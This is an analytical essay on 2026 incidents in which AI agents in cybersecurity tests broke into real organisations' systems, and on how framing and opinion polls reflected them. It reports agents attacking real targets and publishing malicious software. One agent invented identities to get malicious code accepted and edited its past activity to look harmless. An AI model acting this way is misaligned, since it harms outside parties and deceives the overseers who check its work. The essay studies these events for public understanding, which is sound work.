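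Even so, part of the explanation seems to be an ordinary failure. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident. Many agents already had the answer they needed but misunderstood how OpenAI would grade it and kept going. The break-in didn't improve their scores. Removing impossible tasks might therefore prevent much of this behaviour, though it wouldn't show what the agents would do when another goal proved difficult.

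Anthropic changed its mind about how to classify the incidents described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The paper explained that the company had told its models they were in a simulation with no internet access, when in fact a connection was open. Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. It was somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped its attack once it identified the target as real.

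In September Anthropic withdrew much of this interpretation and disclosed a fourth incident. Its researchers had re-run the models from points in the original incidents and changed the evidence they were given. Claude Mythos 5, which had published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, still took offensive actions when the researchers made it clearer that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The newest model had stopped in the original incident, but this may have been luck, because it carried on in most of the re-runs. Anthropic now called the behaviour misaligned and regretted relying on the models' statements to make strong claims about what they believed.

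Anthropic still thinks that a properly isolated test would have prevented the incidents. The two explanations are compatible, since the harm required both an open connection and a model that would use it. Closing the connection removes only the first cause. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30% of the time. Either figure could matter more to someone judging whether the danger has passed.

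The British case is harder to attribute to a faulty setting. AISI's *Incident Report* says that the institute gave the agents internet access on purpose so that they could download tools. One agent invented several identities to persuade a real person to accept malicious code into a public software project. When people challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. In some runs, the institute had wrongly led agents to believe that the task couldn't be solved within its limits, but agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions.

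A reader could easily take these incidents as a fluke or as normal behaviour, depending on whether they saw only the American figure or only the British one. Anthropic's July review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and nine of those ten were among 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about one in five. The rates aren't comparable, because AISI had opened the connection and set a very hard task, while Anthropic counted every run in which a model could have reached the internet.

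Counting companies can also mislead, because the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google all involved the same contractor, Irregular. As evidence about the security of tests, they are closer to one failure than to three. They are better evidence about the models, because systems from three developers attacked real targets when they could reach them. But a fair estimate of how often models do this would also have to include the cases in which a model had an open connection and did not attack real targets.

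Google's silence could also be a signal. The company learned of its incident in late July but felt it didn't need to tell the public, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Its models reportedly took no information, so the direct harm was small. But people who learn of an incident from a newspaper months later may wonder how many others they haven't heard about.

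### From "misconfiguration" to "rogue"

People who described these incidents had to choose words for them, and most of the words favour one reading:

| Word | What it suggests about the cause | What it suggests about the future |
|---|---|---|
| Misconfiguration | Somebody chose the wrong settings | Correct settings will prevent a repeat |
| Reckless | The model cared too little about harm | It may do harm again when a task is difficult |
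| Hack | Something broke in on purpose | Others could be targets |
| Escape | The model got past barriers meant to hold it | It may get past the next ones |
| Rogue | The model turned against its makers | Nobody can rely on it to obey |

Some invented numbers show how much the choice of description could matter. Suppose the chance of another incident in the next year is 5% if the cause was a wrong setting that engineers have since corrected, and 60% if it was a fault in the model's behaviour. A reader who thinks there is a 20% chance that the model was at fault should put the chance of another incident at 16%. If a different description of the same facts raises that 20% to 80%, the reader's estimate should rise to 49%.

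Developers mostly began with words that suggest a failure. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration", and Irregular denied that there had been a "sandbox escape", in which a model breaks out of its isolated test environment. Anthropic wrote in July that its own models had used an open path but that OpenAI's had "escaped", a distinction that was accurate and also convenient for Anthropic. By September, Anthropic was writing of "recklessness", a word for a person who sees a danger and carries on. OpenAI's language changed in the same direction. In July the company described its models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow goal, and in August it called their actions "misaligned" and the incident a "warning shot", which is almost a definition of signal value.

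Many news outlets chose the word "rogue". Examples include The Irish Times' *OpenAI says two of its models went rogue* (2026) and Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026). Both headlines attribute the idea to OpenAI, but the company's announcement didn't use the word. An Associated Press story by Chan (2026) had a fairly neutral headline, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Fortune ran a version with almost the same opening under the headline *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, although Anthropic had said that none of its models deliberately tried to escape.

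Reporters also differed in how clearly they distinguished the cases. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributed the incidents at Meta and Anthropic to configuration errors and explained that OpenAI's agent had found its own way out. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) added Meta to a list of companies with "AI agents going rogue" before giving Meta's explanation.

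Some coverage of Google's incident in September used milder language. Sabin (2026) called it a "mishap" in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, and Kerns (2026) pointed to human error in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*. Reporters may have learned less from the fifth disclosure than from the first, as Bayes' rule would suggest if they had come to expect such incidents. But two headlines are far too few to establish a trend, and the wording may also have been milder because Google's models had done less damage.

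Officials could read an incident in two ways at once. In a letter to Meta's chief executive, the US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called misconfigurations "unacceptable", which treats the incident as carelessness, but also saw "an alarming pattern of malicious behavior". The senator wrote that the models had made successful efforts to get online, though Meta's and Anthropic's had found a connection already open. The senator plainly treated the incident as evidence of worse to come, warning that a more capable model could compromise infrastructure or financial systems and asking whether Meta expected its models to resist being shut down. A politician who wants new rules has a reason to treat an incident this way, and one letter can't represent officials in general.

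AISI chose the more neutral "unsanctioned" and asked people to interpret its findings with caution. Schneier (2026) uses "rogue" in the title, *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, but calls the same conduct "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way nobody wanted. This term usefully describes a system that follows its instructions too single-mindedly, without suggesting that it is hostile.

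Cautious language doesn't necessarily reassure people. When Anthropic referred to a failure of operational security and conceded that its models weren't perfectly aligned, TechSpot mocked this as "corpo-speak" and wrote that the models "went rogue". Calling a model "rogue" may not help a company by shifting the blame to its AI either, since 56% of Britons told YouGov that the company bears the most responsibility for such incidents.

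### The outages of November 2026

People may also suspect AI when there is little sign it was involved. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, technology outages affected Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the cluster of outages drew attention to AI. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack, and Microsoft said its outage didn't stem from AI.

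It was reasonable to ask whether the outages had a common cause, because a summer of break-ins by AI models had made a hidden attack easier to believe in than it would have been a year earlier. But clusters also happen by chance. If newsworthy outages occurred independently at an average of one a week, about 0.4% of weeks would have five or more, or roughly one week every five years. People looking for a pattern may also notice outages they would normally ignore, which makes clusters seem more common than they are.

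AI had an indirect role in at least one case. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to organisations hurrying to fix software flaws that AI had discovered. The discoveries were useful, but people had trouble keeping up with them, and hasty fixes can cause faults of their own. The outage doesn't fit any of the three types, because no AI system broke down, helped a criminal or disobeyed its makers.

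An outage at a bank or an email service would usually have little signal value, but these outages suggest that an earlier series of incidents can make a familiar kind of fault seem ominous. They don't show how many people blamed AI, or whether the official denials convinced them.

### Which AI harms get attention

The incidents in this section are all prominent, so they can't show what usually goes wrong with AI. Researchers often use databases to get a wider view. The AI Incident Database, which is based largely on news coverage, held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them in October 2025. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that the database contains too few minor incidents and too many high-profile ones.

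A rising count of AI incidents could mean that AI has become more dangerous, that people use it more, or that journalists report more of what goes wrong. For example, if people use a type of AI three times as much and recorded incidents double, incidents per use have fallen by a third, but someone who saw only the count would conclude that the AI had become more dangerous.

Robotaxis are an exception, because California requires companies that test them to report collisions, and state records also give the miles driven. Abraham and colleagues therefore used them to check what can be learned from news-based data. They concluded that statistical models of incident counts weren't good enough to determine risk. They proposed instead that panels of experts use the data to judge whether a type of harm is, for example, rare, expanding rapidly or persistent, much as health agencies do in an epidemic.

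The 75 robotaxi incidents in the study had 565 reports, or about 7.5 each, compared with 4.4 per incident for the database as a whole. Robotaxis don't necessarily alarm people more than other AI systems do. Reporters may cover these incidents more because a crash on a public street is easy to film and explain.

Databases can also amplify a risk. Abraham and colleagues recount that the AI Incident Database published a blog post calling fraud with deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people) "a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline described fraud on an "industrial scale" and attributed the finding to a study, so an informal post had gained scientific authority after passing through a single amplification station.

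Even a single event can be classified in more than one way. The OECD's AI incident monitor, which uses AI-generated summaries, has at least two entries for the break-in by Meta's model. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) describes unintentional access with no damage. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) records altered systems and counts this as harm to property. Anyone who tallied the entries without reading them would count two incidents and might put them in different categories.

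News coverage of AI harms goes well beyond incidents. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, analysed 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that described negative effects of AI between January 2022 and October 2024. An article could mention several kinds:

| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, including lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
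| Legal and rights-related, including privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, including overreliance and effects on mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, including child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential, including loss of control and misalignment | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Economic risks such as job losses appeared in about 25% of the articles, more than any other specific concern the researchers report. The theory of signals hardly applies to them, because jobs usually disappear gradually, without a single event that people could take as a warning.

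Misuse for deception and manipulation appeared in 18.5% of articles, more than twice the share for all existential risks combined. Misalignment was only one part of the existential category, so it must have had even less coverage. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, many newspaper readers had probably read much more about people misusing AI than about AI acting against its makers' intentions. If so, the incident could change their beliefs more.

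The study can't show how much coverage ordinary AI failures received, because Allaham and colleagues dropped the category for poor performance, safety faults and interrupted services, where many incidents like the Cruise crash would belong. They used an AI model to sort the articles and kept only the six categories that the model identified well enough.

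## Opinion polls before and after the AI incidents of 2026

If the break-ins by AI models had high signal value, people should have thought similar or worse events were more likely afterwards. No pollster seems to have asked the public about this both before and after, but several repeated more general questions about AI. Hugging Face reported the intrusion on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its own models were responsible, so earlier polls can serve as a baseline.

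### Concern before the incidents

Americans were becoming more negative about AI well before July. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults on 19–23 March, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a survey of 3,270 adults on 4–11 May, found a similar change in views of AI's effect on society.

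The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two waves of one survey. The first ran from 17 February to 20 March with 1,330 adults, and the second from 16 June to 19 July with 1,320. Of these, 1,241 people answered both times. The second wave ended two days before OpenAI's announcement.

| Poll | Opinion | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |
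| Quinnipiac University | AI will reduce the number of jobs | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% (May 2026) |
| Gallup | AI will reduce the number of US jobs | 73% (2025) | 79% (May 2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI will have a negative impact on the US | 42% (February–March 2026) | 39% (June–July 2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | I oppose new data centres in my area | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) |

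Anyone who compared the autumn of 2026 with 2025 would therefore probably have found more concern even if the incidents had made no difference.

The rise was less steady than it looks in the table. Gallup's 39% was close to the 40% it found in 2023, with two calmer years in between. Part of Quinnipiac's 11-point increase came from people forming an opinion, since the share without one fell from 18% to 11%. Among those who gave an opinion, the share expecting more harm rose eight points, from 54% to 62%. In the Annenberg surveys, people's expectations of AI's impact on the country hardly changed in the four months before the incidents.

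The levels also depend on the wording. Quinnipiac's 55% and Gallup's 39% came from polls less than two months apart, but Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys and also finds that many people choose a middle answer when pollsters offer one. A before-and-after comparison therefore needs the same question and the same answer choices.

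### The same questions afterwards

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September under the same title as the March poll, repeated the question about daily life. It found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected more good than harm, compared with 55% and 34% in March.

If the September sample was about as large as the one in March, the two-point fall has a margin of error of almost five points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of about seven points to a rise of about three. If concern had kept rising at its earlier rate of about a point a month, it would have reached 61%.

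This is good evidence that the incidents didn't turn large numbers of Americans against AI in general. It's weaker evidence about signal value, because someone can read that AI models broke into a software company, conclude that worse break-ins are coming, and still expect AI to affect their own daily life much as before.

The September poll could also have missed a temporary rise. Quinnipiac released it ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement, and Burns found that reactions to several other disasters fell by half in about 45 to 90 days. A six-point jump in July might have shrunk to three points by then, which would be too small for a poll of this size to detect.

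Another poll came much sooner after the news. On 25–27 July YouGov (2026) asked 1,559 adult citizens about the pace of AI, and 63% said it was advancing too quickly. YouGov (2026) had reported answers to what looks like the same question from 29 May to 1 June:

| Think AI is advancing too quickly | 29 May–1 June | 25–27 July |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 71% | 68% |
| Independents | 59% | 65% |
| Republicans | 66% | 56% |

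A simple average of the three groups falls from 65% to 63%, so there is again no sign of a jump. But many people probably hadn't heard about the break-in yet, and the question is only indirectly about danger. Someone who thought in May that AI was moving too quickly because of jobs might have learned about the break-in in July and given the same answer for an additional reason.

It is harder to say whether any alarm lasted. The best-known October figures come from a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) dates the interviews to 24–28 September, so the poll isn't really a later reading than Quinnipiac's. Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults on 9–13 October for ABC News and The Washington Post. Roser reports that 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% "extremely good", but this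 is a single reading.

A third wave of the Annenberg survey would be particularly useful because the same people could answer again. Judging by the precision of the first two waves, a third could usually detect a change of about five percentage points in the share who expect AI to harm the country.

### Questions about AI acting on its own

Some of the September polls asked about dangers closer to the incidents. Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of those polled, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. In March, 38% had been very concerned and 42% somewhat concerned, but that question was about AI in general. The combined figures, 80% in March and 73% in September, therefore don't show that concern fell.

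Quinnipiac University also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. In response, 52% said humans using AI and 33% said autonomous agents. Even after a summer of misalignment incidents, more Americans were worried about misuse. The incidents may still have raised the share more worried about autonomous agents, but we can't tell because Quinnipiac hadn't asked the question earlier.

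A CBS News poll published on 18 September has the same problem. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that the public wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. A misalignment incident should increase this type of worry, but the poll measured it only once.

In April 2023, YouGov (2023) surveyed 20,810 American adults and found that 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI might wipe out humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives (45% to 44%).

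These readings are more than three years apart, so the change among liberals could have happened long before the incidents. The political divide also needs an explanation. If people had simply updated their estimates after a break-in, conservatives should have become more concerned too, unless they hadn't heard about it, trusted the reports less or saw it as less relevant.

### Trends that come from the wording

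Comparing answers to different questions can produce almost any trend. For example, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63% for 17–23 February. In the AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September, 64% said AI was developing too quickly. These two figures make it look as if opinion did not change.

But 16% of Pew's respondents were not sure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three speeds. Among people who chose, the share saying "too quickly" was 75% in February and 65% in September. Depending on whether we count the unsure, the two polls suggest either no change or a ten-point fall, and either result is little evidence about the effect of the incidents.

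Fear of extinction, by contrast, seems to have risen. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). When Politico surveyed more than 2,000 adults in September, about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). Common Dreams puts the figure at 63% (2026, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*).

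Fear may have risen over the summer, but the more than twofold difference between these two polls doesn't show by how much, because their wording differs. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 20% could reasonably call it moderate but would not call it likely. In the Politico poll, only 17% were "almost certain" that AI could wipe out humanity.

Support for a pause in AI development seems to have collapsed if we ignore the wording:

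| When | What people supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | An immediate pause until developers prove that AI is safe | Just under two-thirds |
| September 2026, Politico | Pausing development outright | 48% |
| September 2026, Quinnipiac | Stopping work on powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety | 30% |

The first figure comes from the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The last figure is probably so low because Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47% chose to slow development. People who would accept a pause if asked only about that may prefer a milder measure when it is offered.

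### Whom Britons held responsible

YouGov asked Britons directly about the summer's incidents, though its article gives neither the dates of the interviews nor the size of the sample. When it asked who bears the most responsibility, the answers were:

| Most responsible | Share |
|---|---|
| The company that built and deployed the AI system | 56% |
| Individual researchers or engineers | 14% |
| Government | 8% |
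| The company whose systems the AI entered | 7% |
| Don't know | 14% |

People also chose from several ways to prevent such incidents. Sixty-four percent supported legal liability for companies, 61% wanted stricter government regulation of testing, 42% wanted independent audits before deployment, and only 24% favoured self-regulation by the industry.

These answers suggest that Britons took the incidents mainly as a sign of bad management. In the study of 108 hazard events, the public also responded more strongly when it thought managers were incompetent. Someone who thinks a company was careless in its testing has reason to support penalties for carelessness and outside checks on the tests. Self-regulation would leave control with the managers whom the incident had discredited.

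YouGov's description of the events probably encouraged this reading. Its article refers to AI systems "gaining unauthorised access" to the internet and to other organisations' computers "during internal testing". The first phrase makes the AI the actor, but the second places the events inside a company's own procedures. The reported answers add up to 99%, so almost no one could have blamed the AI itself, as some mock jurors did in the study by Nguyen and colleagues.

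The contractor that had set up several of the tests wasn't among the reported answers either. Respondents who blamed it would have had to choose the AI company, the engineers or "don't know". YouGov also asks in the article how to prevent "rogue AI outbreaks", so even YouGov mixed the language of failure with that of misalignment.

A person could also hold OpenAI fully responsible for an incident without expecting another, because they think the company has learned from it. YouGov didn't report what Britons would have said in June either, when many would presumably have already wanted companies to pay for damage their products cause.

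American polls show that distrust of AI companies and support for regulation were already high before the incidents, though the incidents may have added to the distrust. In May, 27% told Gallup that they trusted businesses some or a lot to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. In the second Annenberg wave, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 65% in the first, a difference that chance could explain. In September, 74% told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

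### Jobs, data centres and warnings from executives

Before July, the fastest-rising concerns were about jobs and had little to do with AI systems disobeying people. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who told Quinnipiac University that AI would reduce the number of jobs rose by 14 points, a larger increase than in the share who expected it to harm their daily lives. The share of employed people who worried that AI might make their own job obsolete rose from 21% to 30%. In Britain, King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reported in May that seven in ten people were worried about AI's economic effects.

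Data centres were another cause. Opposition to local ones rose 12 points between the Annenberg waves, the only clear shift in opinion, while views of AI's effect on the country stayed flat. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 72% of opponents gave electricity costs as a reason, 64% water use and 41% noise. Electricity costs can change people's views of the AI industry without changing how likely they think a model is to break into a bank.

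These concerns make the AP-NORC results hard to interpret. About eight in ten people said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, which fits the theory that the incidents alarmed them. But Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about as many people gave protecting workers the same importance. If the incidents explain the first answer, something else must explain the second, and that other cause might also explain part of the first. A truck driver in the article worried mainly about losing work to self-driving trucks, but also mentioned the film *Terminator*.

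The effect of AI executives' warnings on public opinion is even harder to separate from that of the incidents, because the warnings came just before most of the September polls. Around 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for American AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the call. A researcher had also recently left Anthropic, accusing the company of "gambling with our lives".

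The timing of the polls fits the warnings somewhat better than the break-ins. YouGov's poll in late July showed no jump, but the headline of its report on the 18–21 September poll, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), described a clear change. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* linked its results to that week's series of warnings rather than the summer's incidents. But the polls asked different questions, news of the break-ins may have taken weeks to reach most people, and Google's incident also became public in September.

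The warnings may themselves be signals, so it would be a mistake to treat them only as a nuisance to remove from the data. One of the original framework's examples of a signal is a company official who resigns on grounds of conscience, and an executive who asks for a slowdown may have a similar effect. In the Politico poll, only 26% thought AI leaders' warnings about extinction were a marketing stunt.

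The warnings could also have been a ripple effect of the incidents. If the break-ins helped persuade executives to speak out, attributing all of September's alarm to the speeches would understate the effect of the break-ins. Attributing the alarm to the break-ins would overstate their effect if the executives would have spoken anyway. The polls don't show whether the break-ins influenced the executives' decision to speak.

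Politics may have widened the differences between groups. President Trump opposed slowing AI development, and in the AP-NORC poll 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly. Some of this division predated the incidents. In a Pew survey of 3,488 adults on 22–28 June, reported by Roser, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI.

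Fear of AI also doesn't necessarily make it a political priority. In the poll Jain describes, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI would probably make humanity extinct but still didn't put it in their top two. Even if a later incident raised people's estimate of the danger, it might do little to change how they vote.

### When campaigners tell people about an incident

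Focus groups run by the research company Engagious came closer than the polls to comparing the incidents with the executives' warnings. These were "dial tests", in which people turn a dial to show how they react to each part of a message, and they aimed to find a persuasive case for AI regulation. The company's memo, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), describes two rounds with conservative and liberal men and women, on 28–29 July and on 13 and 20 August. It doesn't name the client.

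In the first round, the researchers used a script that gave warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second, they replaced the warnings with a simple account of the break-in at Hugging Face. Engagious reports that this had a "sizable persuasive effect", and that risks that had sounded like fearmongering now seemed plausible. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

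This is what we'd expect if the incident had high signal value for people who learned about it. It also suggests why the national polls moved little, since an event can horrify a focus group without affecting people who missed the news. The contrast between liberals and conservatives in the first round resembles YouGov's long-term figures on extinction, in which only liberals became more worried. Warnings from executives might produce that pattern more easily than the break-in, which seems to have persuaded both sides.

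But the tests show how people respond to a campaign message, not to news. The script summarised the incident as a model "escaping" its sandbox, hacking others and engaging in deception. This summary came between a list of current problems, such as lost jobs and harm to children, and a list of future catastrophes. A neutral report that also mentioned the impossible test questions and the lack of serious damage might have alarmed people less.

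Between the rounds, the researchers also replaced a weak argument, that AI makes people stupid, with a stronger one, that AI is dehumanising. They also began acknowledging that the risks sounded like science fiction, which may have made sceptical participants more willing to listen. The memo gives no scores for the change in people's views and no number of participants, so readers can't judge how large the effect was or how much of it came from the incident.

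In the first round, participants also supported six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Strong support for testing rules or human control may therefore reveal little about how dangerous people think AI is. Measuring signal value still requires asking people what they expect to happen next.
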